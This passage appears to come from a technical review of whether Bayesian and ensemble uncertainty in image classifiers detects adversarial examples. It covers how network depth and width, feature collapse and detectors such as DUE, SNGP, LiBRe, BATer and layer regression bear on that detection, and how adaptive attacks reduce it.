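Each $a_i(x)$ is a linear function of the input, and the square of its positive part is convex, so between any two points it never rises above the straight line joining them. A sum of convex functions is also convex, so the variance at any input between two others cannot exceed the larger of their two variances. If the variance is 0.01 at two training points, it is at most 0.01 everywhere between them, however far apart they are. For mean-field inference, Foong and colleagues prove a looser limit along certain lines, the sum of the two variances, which is 0.02 in this example.

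This is a fault of the approximations. On two clusters of points, HMC and the matching Gaussian process both gave much higher uncertainty in the gap between the clusters than at the data. An attack that moves an image from one class towards another could put it in such a gap, where dropout may fail to show the high uncertainty that the true posterior would give.

A second hidden layer removes the mathematical limit. Foong and colleagues proved that networks of either kind with two hidden layers can approximate any continuous variance function, provided dropout is not applied to the inputs. But training may not find those settings, and they report that similar failures can persist in deeper networks. Antorán and colleagues also saw these failures in networks with two and three layers.

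*Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks* (2022) reports a better outcome. A mean-field network with three layers of 100 units showed considerable uncertainty between clusters, though less than HMC did, while a one-layer network showed little. The experiments covered a range of weightings between the prior and the data, which may explain the difference. When Antorán and colleagues gave the data up to 16 times its normal weight, the error bars shrank. Depth can therefore improve an approximation's uncertainty, but not reliably.

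### Image classifiers from 18 to 152 layers

*Scaling Laws for Uncertainty in Deep Learning* (Rosso, Rossi and colleagues, 2025) includes the deepest networks in these comparisons. In a preliminary experiment, the researchers trained ResNets with 18, 50, 101 and 152 layers on CIFAR-10 and averaged the mutual information over the test images. This average rose with network size under IVON, a variational method designed for large networks, but barely changed under dropout.

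The last three of these ResNets have the same block type and layer widths and differ only in the number of blocks, so comparing them nearly isolates the effect of depth, although the parameter count also rises from 25.6 million to 60.2 million. Rosso and colleagues suspect that the flat dropout result reflects a limitation of the method.

In their vision transformers, by contrast, mutual information with dropout fell slowly, by less than 37% for a tenfold increase in parameters. The researchers enlarged these models by adding attention heads, which combine information from different places in the image, while keeping the depth at either 6 or 12 layers. Because depth was again fixed, this trend belongs with the results on wider networks.

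### How both patterns can hold

In these studies, epistemic uncertainty mostly fell as networks got wider, and mostly rose or stayed the same as they got deeper. The main exception is dropout on inputs outside the range of the training data.

Differences between the tasks may contribute to the contrast. Antorán and colleagues fitted curves, where two networks' outputs can differ by any amount. Kirsch, like Fellaji and Pennerath, trained classifiers, where variance and mutual information are small whenever the averaged prediction is confident. If wider classifiers are more confident, that alone would lower both scores.

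Cardelli and colleagues measured a ratio, which can fall even as uncertainty grows with depth. In the earlier Gaussian process example with two training images, the clean image's variance rose over the first few layers while the ratio of altered to clean variance fell. Error bars alone would have made the model seem more cautious with depth. Neither Antorán and colleagues nor Rosso and colleagues report how much more uncertain their networks were on altered inputs than on clean ones, so their results neither support nor refute the claim that depth weakens the signal.

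### From foreign data to attacks

How well a network detects pictures from another dataset also does not reliably predict how well it detects attacks. Däubener and Fischer's variational network separated letters from clothing well, but did worse than chance at detecting attacked clothing pictures. An attacker searches for inputs that produce a particular answer, while pictures from another dataset are not chosen this way. The slight improvement in Kirsch's AUROC therefore does not show that wider networks would detect attacks better.

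*On Information-Theoretic Measures of Predictive Uncertainty* (2024) tests detection of FGSM adversarial images and compares ensembles of ResNet-18, DenseNet-169 and RegNet networks on out-of-distribution data. These networks differ greatly in depth, but also in how their layers connect. The best score for out-of-distribution data was a measure of aleatoric uncertainty for DenseNet and RegNet, and was equivalent to a measure of total uncertainty for ResNet-18. Epistemic uncertainty alone was not the best score for any of the three.

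Neither study isolates the effect of depth on detecting adversarial examples. Feng and colleagues come closest, because they tested networks with four and 18 layers against the same attacks on the same data, but those networks differed in more than depth.

### A direct test of depth

The missing experiment is to train networks of the same width but different depths on the same images, then attack all of them. On MNIST, for example, the networks could have 2, 4, 8 and 16 hidden layers of 256 units. The number of weights would increase from about 0.27 million to 1.19 million, so the experiment needs a control for parameter count. A network with two hidden layers of 762 units could serve as the control, because it has almost exactly as many weights as the 16-layer network. If detection got worse in the 16-layer network but not in this wide one, depth would be the likely cause.

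The method of measuring uncertainty must stay the same at every depth. Ensembles are the most practical choice. They should have the same number of members at every depth, because that number affects both the level and the noise of the scores. The members must also be trained separately from the start. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues fitted a curve to character-level language models that shared different amounts of their early training. It predicts that models sharing the first half of training would have about 63% less disagreement than fully independent models. Running HMC on the smaller networks would help show whether any change comes from the posterior itself or from the ensemble's approximation to it.

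The experiment should include both plain networks and networks with residual connections, because the infinite-width theory predicts that the signal fades faster in the plain ones. One can also compute the matching Gaussian process for the same images. If the trained networks followed the Gaussian process's curve, they would provide much better evidence for the theory than a general decline would. Repeating the test with several training-set sizes would also be useful, since more data raised the variance ratio in Cardelli and colleagues' experiment and changed the direction of Fellaji and Pennerath's results.

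Each network should face PGD aimed at the ensemble's averaged prediction, with the same budget and number of steps, and then an adaptive attack that also lowers the variance:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \; L(x+\delta, y) - \lambda\, V(x+\delta) .$$

Here $L$ is the classifier's loss, $V$ is the predictive variance, and $\lambda$ sets how much weight the attacker gives to evading the detector. The researchers would need to try several values of $\lambda$ for each network, since a value that works at one depth may be too small at another. Testing random noise of the same size and foreign images would show whether any change is specific to attacks.

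Confidence is the hardest variable to control. If attacks can more easily drive deeper networks to high confidence in the wrong class, those networks will show lower variance under attack for that reason alone. Variance was lower for this reason when Feinman and colleagues ran BIM for a fixed number of steps. One remedy is to compare only attacked images that every network misclassifies with similar confidence, say between 90% and 95%, and to report those results alongside the results for all successful attacks.

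For each depth, the experiment should report the clean variance, the ratio of attacked to clean variance, the AUROC, and the detection rate at a 1% false positive rate. With 1,000 clean and 1,000 attacked images, the sampling error of an AUROC near 0.75 is about 0.01. Differences between training runs would probably change the AUROC by more than that, so each ensemble would need to be trained several times.

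The detection rate should be measured twice at each depth, once with the cut-off carried over from the shallowest network and once with a cut-off reset on clean images. If only the carried-over cut-off fails, depth has changed the level of the variance and recalibration is enough. If the AUROC also falls under the fixed attack, at matched confidence and only in the deep networks, the variance itself has become less informative, as the Gaussian process results suggest. If the AUROC falls only under the adaptive attack, deeper networks still give a signal when the attacker doesn't try to hide it, but they make it easier to hide.

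## Detectors that read hidden layers or keep inputs apart

A trained network can also lose the variance signal through feature collapse, where it maps two very different inputs to nearly the same hidden representation (the activations that reach the output layer). The predictions for both inputs, and any variance computed from the output layer, are then nearly the same. Separately trained networks can still disagree unless they all collapse the same pair. But a detector whose sampled models share their hidden layers, like the one in Smith and Gal's cats-and-dogs test, cannot recover the difference between the inputs.

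The evening-out in infinitely wide networks has a similar effect to feature collapse, but it comes from depth and happens even with random weights, whereas feature collapse comes from training. None of the experiments below varied only the number of layers.

### How training squeezes inputs together

*On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues, 2021) studies networks whose output layer is a Gaussian process. The network turns an image into a list of features, and the kernel compares features instead of pixels. With one training image and a standard kernel, the variance at a feature distance $d$ from that image is $1 - e^{-d^2}$, which is 0.98 at a distance of 2 and 0.01 at a distance of 0.1. If the network places a photographed house number 0.1 away from a training picture of a truck, the Gaussian process labels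 it a truck with low variance, however different the pixels are.

The usual training objective encourages this. Once the model fits the labels, the main term left to minimise is

$$\log \det\big(K + \sigma^2 I\big),$$

where $K$ holds the kernel values between training images and $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance. Take two training images and a noise variance of 0.01. If their features are far apart, the determinant is about 1.02. If the features are close enough for a kernel value of 0.99, it is 0.04, which scores much better. The pressure acts on training images, but a network that squeezes those together can squeeze unfamiliar inputs in with them.

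### Limiting how far each layer can shrink or stretch distances

The remedy is to make the network $h$ roughly preserve distances:

$$L_1\, d(x,x') \;\le\; \|h(x)-h(x')\| \;\le\; L_2\, d(x,x'), \qquad L_1 > 0 .$$

A function with both limits is called bi-Lipschitz. The lower limit rules out collapse, and the upper one keeps the function smooth enough to generalise.

Residual connections and spectral normalisation are meant to provide these limits. A residual block computes $x + g(x)$. Spectral normalisation rescales the weights inside $g$ according to the most they can stretch any vector, so that $g$ multiplies distances by at most some constant $c$. If $c$ is below 1, the block multiplies distances by a factor between $1-c$ and $1+c$. With $c = 0.5$, two inputs at a distance of 1 end up between 0.5 and 1.5 apart.

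The limits compound with depth, so after ten such blocks the guaranteed range runs from about 0.001 to 58. A real network may do much better than this, but the guarantee is too loose to be of much use in a deep network.

Liu, Padhy and colleagues (2022), in *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness*, add a Gaussian process output layer to a network of this kind and call the result SNGP, for spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process. They first ask what a classifier should predict if nothing is known about the labels of unfamiliar inputs and it wants to limit the worst case. For a common family of error measures, the answer is a mixture:

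$$p(y \mid x) = P(\text{familiar})\; p_{\text{model}}(y \mid x) + P(\text{unfamiliar})\,\frac{1}{K},$$

with $K$ classes. If the model gives a class 95% and there is a 20% chance that the input is familiar, a ten-class mixture gives that class 27%. To compute the mixture, the model has to know how far an input is from its training data. In a toy problem with two interlocking crescents of points, neither spectral normalisation nor the Gaussian process was enough alone. Either one by itself left the network confident in places far from the data.

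Van Amersfoort and colleagues' own method, DUE (deterministic uncertainty estimation), differs from SNGP mainly in how it approximates the Gaussian process. SNGP uses a fixed number of random features, which makes the output layer an ordinary linear model whose uncertainty shrinks everywhere given enough data. In a curve-fitting test, SNGP's error bars in a region without data were wide after 1,000 training points but as narrow as those at the data after a million. DUE summarises the data with a small set of representative points and kept its error bars wide in both cases. The shrinkage is a fault of SNGP's approximation, since more data made altered images stand out more in Cardelli and colleagues' experiment with exact Gaussian processes.

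The main image experiment trained models on CIFAR-10 and tested whether they could distinguish CIFAR-10 test photographs from SVHN images of house numbers. SV-DKL and GPDNN are two older methods that put a Gaussian process on a neural network.

| Model | Network | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| SV-DKL, no limits | VGG-19 | 93.6% | 0.498 |
| GPDNN, no limits | VGG-19 | 93.7% | 0.876 |
| SV-DKL, with limits | Wide ResNet | 95.7% | 0.959 |
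| DUE | Wide ResNet | 95.6% | 0.958 |
| SNGP | Wide ResNet | 96.0% | 0.940 |
| Ordinary network | Wide ResNet | 96.2% | 0.932 |
| Ensemble of five | Wide ResNet | 96.6% | 0.967 |

Van Amersfoort and colleagues attribute the jump from 0.498 to 0.959 to the limits on distance, but they also changed the network from a VGG-19 without residual connections to a Wide ResNet. An ordinary Wide ResNet with no Gaussian process reached 0.932, so the step from 0.932 to 0.958 is a fairer estimate of what DUE adds. All of these results use predictive entropy as the score, so they are weak evidence about variance itself.

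The test did not include adversarial images, and there is reason to expect these methods to work less well on them. An adversarial image is constructed to be close to a clean one, and the upper limit on stretching keeps its features close too, so a variance that depends on distance should barely rise. The same limit may make the classifier harder to fool, but that would not improve detection.

### Why downsampling breaks the guarantee

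Smith, Huang and colleagues (2021) prove in *Can convolutional ResNets approximately preserve input distances?* that the guarantee does not apply to the networks people use in practice. No function from a higher-dimensional space to a lower-dimensional one can be bi-Lipschitz. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers and DUE's feature list has 640, so at any image there are at least 2,432 independent directions in which a small step leaves the features almost unchanged. Many such steps together can change the image a lot while hardly changing the features. The guarantee also requires $c$ below 1, but DUE used 3 on CIFAR-10, and most similar work gets its best results with values above 1.

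Three of the paper's authors also worked on DUE. The paper accepts that such methods perform well and attributes this to the networks preserving coarse differences between images. Layers that shrink an image discard its fine detail (high spatial frequencies) and keep its broad shapes (low frequencies). Under certain conditions, a residual block cannot erase a low-frequency difference, so that difference reaches the final layer.

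One condition is that low frequencies dominate the difference between the two images, both at the input and in the intermediate layers. In a ten-layer network trained on FashionMNIST with $c$ below 1, the condition held for 86% of the inputs but for only 18% to 51% of the hidden outputs checked. The property the theorem derives from this condition still held in every case. Even without spectral normalisation, the property held in at least 86% of cases, so it is less clear how much the normalisation contributes.

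Natural images rarely collapsed to nearly the same features in these tests, but Smith and colleagues found pairs that did by searching for them. Their algorithm takes random steps, removing from each the part that would change the distance between the features, and it produced images far from the original with nearly the same features. When they filtered out high frequencies after every block, the search no longer found low-frequency changes that did this, but high-frequency changes still left the features nearly the same, and accuracy fell a lot. The search is not an attack on a classifier, because it looks for large changes that leave the features alone, but it shows that good results on natural images do not guarantee protection against someone who can optimise the input.

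### Taking the uncertainty from an earlier layer

Jimenez and Katzfuss (2025), in *Probabilistic Skip Connections for Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Neural Networks*, leave the trained network as it is and look for a layer where collapse has not happened yet. For each layer they compute

$$\frac{\text{variance of the features within classes}}{\text{total variance of the features}} .$$

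If the variance within classes is 1 and the variance between class averages is 4, the ratio is 0.2, which is their cut-off for collapse. Among the layers above the cut-off, they pick the one where assigning each image to the nearest class average is most accurate. They then compress that layer's output, fit a Gaussian to each class, and treat an input as unfamiliar if its features are improbable under all the Gaussians.

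In a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10, the chosen layer had a ratio of 0.28, and assigning each image to the nearest class average gave the correct class for 95% of images. So the network could separate the classes before it discarded most of the variation within them. Training the same network with spectral normalisation delayed the collapse of this variation until the final layer.

The gain in detection was largest for a network without residual connections. For a VGG-16 trained on digits, using the chosen layer instead of the last hidden layer raised the AUROC for detecting clothing pictures from 0.93 to 1.0. A ResNet-18 scored 0.99 with the last layer, the chosen layer and spectral normalisation, so the task was too easy to show a difference between the three. Both networks became slightly worse at recognising ambiguous digits with the chosen layer, as the AUROC fell from 0.98 to 0.95 for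 the VGG-16 and from 0.97 to 0.93 for the ResNet-18.

Jimenez and Katzfuss did not test adversarial images. Their ratio measures variation among ordinary images, and a layer could keep that variation while losing the directions in which an attack moves an image.

Earlier layers are not always better. In *The Hidden Uncertainty in a Neural Network's Activations*, Postels, Blum and colleagues (2020) fitted a probability distribution to the activations of several layers in the same network and scored each input by how improbable its activations were. They expected early layers to flag more inputs as unfamiliar, because a layer can discard information about the input but cannot add any. The table gives AUROCs for four layers, from the shallowest to the deepest tested, and for an ensemble of ten networks. The MNIST network was fully connected and was read at layers 1, 4, 7 and 10. The others were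 ResNet-18s, read at layers 1, 9, 19 and 34 in the paper's numbering.

| Trained on | Tested on | Shallowest | | | Deepest | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Clothing | 0.975 | 0.922 | 0.855 | 0.811 | 0.896 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.991 | 0.974 | 0.934 | 0.907 | 0.976 |
| SVHN | SVHN, rotated 90° | 0.615 | 0.646 | 0.689 | 0.918 | 0.957 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.042 | 0.029 | 0.091 | 0.736 | 0.723 |

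The shallow layers gave better results in the top two rows and much worse results in the other two. The early layers of a convolutional network represent small details, which stay much the same when a picture is rotated. In the last row, the shallow layers scored house numbers as more typical than the CIFAR-10 photographs the network was trained on. Postels and colleagues note that models which estimate the probability of an image directly can fail in the same way.

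Their tests used foreign, noisy, flipped and rotated images but no attacks, and compared layers within one network. Training shapes every layer of a network to suit its total depth, so a weaker signal at layer 10 than at layer 1 is not evidence that a ten-layer network gives a weaker signal than a shallow one.

### LiBRe: an ensemble of the last layers

Deng, Yang and colleagues designed *LiBRe*, short for lightweight Bayesian refinement, for adversarial inputs. It starts from a trained network and makes several copies of the last few layers, such as the last residual block of a ResNet-50. The copies share all the earlier layers. During further training, each image in a batch goes to one randomly chosen copy, so the copies become different from one another. This takes little more computation than training one network.

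The detector measures how much the hidden features differ between copies, instead of the output probabilities. If $z_t$ is the feature list from sample $t$ and $\bar z$ is the average over $T$ samples, the score is

$$U(x) = \frac{1}{T-1}\Big(\sum_{t=1}^{T} \|z_t\|^2 - T\,\|\bar z\|^2\Big).$$

This measure is the sum of the features' variances. It works for tasks without class probabilities, such as comparing faces. Like the Gaussian process variance, it has no upper limit that shrinks as the model becomes more confident.

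Deng and colleagues doubted that Bayesian uncertainty alone would rise on attacked images, so they trained the network to make it rise. They added uniform random noise to training images, ran each noisy image through two copies of the network, and rewarded differences between the copies' features, up to a maximum. They reported that this greatly improved detection but conceded that it moved the model away from the true posterior. The score therefore partly reflects training to detect altered images and no longer measures only epistemic uncertainty.

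The argument for training on noise is that noisy images "encompass all kinds of adversarial examples". Random noise could produce any adversarial image within the budget, but it is extremely unlikely to do so. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, random noise typically moves the image only about 0.15% as far along FGSM's direction as FGSM itself does. Training on noise may still help the detector catch attacks, but only experiments can show that. It also encourages the detector to flag harmless noisy images, which Feinman and colleagues counted as false alarms.

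LiBRe is still vulnerable to feature collapse in the early layers, because all copies share them. If those layers give an attacked image almost the same activations as a clean image of the wrong class, every copy receives almost the same input for both images, and their scores will be almost the same.

### BATer: hidden activations under random weights

*Detecting Adversarial Examples with Bayesian Neural Network* (Li, Hsieh and colleagues, 2021) introduces BATer, which gives every weight a Gaussian distribution and runs an image through the network several times. For each chosen layer, it pools the activations from all the runs and measures their Wasserstein distance from those of training images in the predicted class. For two lists of equal length, you can calculate this distance by sorting both and averaging the gaps between matching values, so the lists 0, 1, 2 and 1, 1, 4 are a distance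 of 1 apart. A logistic regression combines the distances from several layers into a decision.

BATer's score mixes differences between sampled models with differences between units in the same layer, so it is not predictive variance. An attack that only made all activations larger would raise the score.

Against fixed attacks on CIFAR-10, the score's AUROC was 0.995 for FGSM, 0.971 for PGD and 0.980 for Carlini–Wagner. Unlike output variance, the score did not become less accurate when the attacker aimed for more confident mistakes. Its AUROC was 0.999 and 0.995 on two higher-confidence versions of Carlini–Wagner, although Li and colleagues chose different layers for those attacks.

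That choice of layers matters because, on CIFAR-10, PGD changed the distribution of activations most in the late layers, while Carlini–Wagner changed it most in some of the early ones. BATer picks its layers by testing them on adversarial examples, so these results, like Feinman and colleagues', mainly concern attacks the detector has seen.

Random weights seemed to help a great deal. When Li and colleagues applied the same procedure to an ordinary network with fixed weights, the AUROC for PGD on CIFAR-10 was between 0.41 and 0.73, depending on the class, compared with 0.92 to 0.995 for the Bayesian network. However, the two versions also differed in the number of runs per image, with only one for the ordinary network and several for the Bayesian one.

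Li and colleagues also designed an attack on the detector. They had noticed that PGD increases the spread of activations within a layer, so they added a penalty to PGD that keeps the scores of different classes close together. The table gives detection rates at false positive rates of 1% and 5%, first for ordinary PGD and then for the modified attack.

| Data | AUROC | Detected, 1% | Detected, 5% |
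|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.971 / 0.893 | 81.3% / 0.2% | 88.1% / 32.1% |
| MNIST | 0.989 / 0.945 | 73.3% / 51.9% | 95.7% / 73.9% |
| ImageNet subset | 0.976 / 0.915 | 72.9% / 22.1% | 90.4% / 60.7% |

The paper calls the CIFAR-10 result "not bad", which is fair for the AUROC but not for the detection rate. At a cut-off that rejects 1% of clean images, the detector caught only 0.2% of attacked ones, so it rejected clean images five times as often as attacked ones. The attack was also fairly crude. Li and colleagues found it hard to compute gradients through the sampling and the Wasserstein distance, so they targeted one visible symptom instead of the detector's score. An attacker who approximated those gradients could probably do better.

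### Layer regression: predicting late features from early ones

In *Detecting Adversarial Examples*, Mumcu and Yilmaz (2024) propose layer regression, which needs neither sampled models nor a variance. They start from the observation that an attack makes a small change to the input but a large change to the output, so the disturbance must grow in between. They train a small network on clean images to predict the features of the last hidden layer from the activations of a few earlier layers, and use the squared prediction error as the score. This error is small on clean images and larger on attacked ones. The early activations of an attacked image are still nearly normal, so the small network predicts roughly the features of the clean image, but the actual features are those of a different class.

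The 2024 paper starts from a claimed theorem that the largest change in the last layer's output always exceeds the largest change in the first layer's, but this is false in general. In a ReLU network, multiplying the first layer's weights and biases by 1,000 and dividing the next layer's weights by 1,000 leaves every prediction the same. The first layer's change becomes 1,000 times as large, while the last layer outputs probabilities, which cannot change by more than 1. The published version, *Universal and Efficient Detection of Adversarial Data* (Mumcu and Yilmaz, 2025), calls the claim a conjecture and supports it with measurements on a ResNet-50, where each change is divided by the size of the activations.

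Choosing the early layers involves a compromise, which the 2024 paper measured on DeiT, an image transformer trained on CIFAR-100. PIF is an attack that changes the image patch by patch.

| Layers used for the prediction | AUROC, PGD | AUROC, PIF |
|---|---|---|
| First attention layer | 0.697 | 0.744 |
| Layers 5, 6 and 7 | 0.867 | 0.972 |
| Layers 8, 13 and 17 | 0.751 | 0.746 |
| Last attention layer | 0.567 | 0.521 |

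The attack barely disturbs the first layer, but the late features are hard to predict from it. They are easy to predict from the last attention layer, but the attack has already disturbed that layer, so the prediction shifts with the features and the error stays small.

With fixed attacks, the results were very good. Over six classifiers and seven attacks, the average AUROC was 0.982 on ImageNet and 0.970 on CIFAR-100, and the lowest single result was 0.846. The check takes 0.4 milliseconds per image, against three seconds for EPS-AD, a detector of similar accuracy that uses a diffusion model. (The 2025 paper puts the difference at 1.3 million times, but its own timings give about 7,500.)

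The 2024 paper left attacks on the detector to future work. The 2025 paper tested one on a vision transformer, using 200 steps of PGD to maximise the classifier's loss minus the detector's score. The attack lowered the detector's AUROC from 0.99 to about 0.80. Mumcu and Yilmaz also shuffle the early-layer activations at test time to make the detector harder to attack. With three layers there are only six possible orders, so an attacker could average the gradient over all of them.

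The adaptive results suggest that the attack may have been too weak. The AUROC was 0.81 at budgets of both 4/255 and 128/255, and never fell below 0.78 in between. A budget of 128/255 is enough to turn any picture into flat grey, so an attack that does no better with it is probably not using the extra budget. Feng and colleagues recommend raising the budget for this reason. The attack also gave the detector's score a single fixed weight, and other weights might have worked better. The figure of 0.80 is therefore best read as an upper estimate of how well the detector withstands an informed attacker.

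### How depth could help a detector

Variance thresholding on a Gaussian process loses its signal as added layers make all inputs look alike. Layer regression instead depends on a contrast between layers of one trained network, which extra layers could increase. In a deeper network, an attack has more steps to amplify a small disturbance, and the defender has more layers to read before the disturbance has grown.

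This does not contradict the infinite-width theory, because the theory describes typical pairs of inputs in networks with random weights, while an attacker picks the rare direction that a trained network amplifies.

Depth could also hurt layer regression, because late features become harder to predict as more layers separate them from the early ones. The DeiT results show both effects inside a single network. Mumcu and Yilmaz's six classifiers differ in depth, but also in almost everything else. They range from convolutional networks to transformers, so their scores cannot show which effect is stronger.
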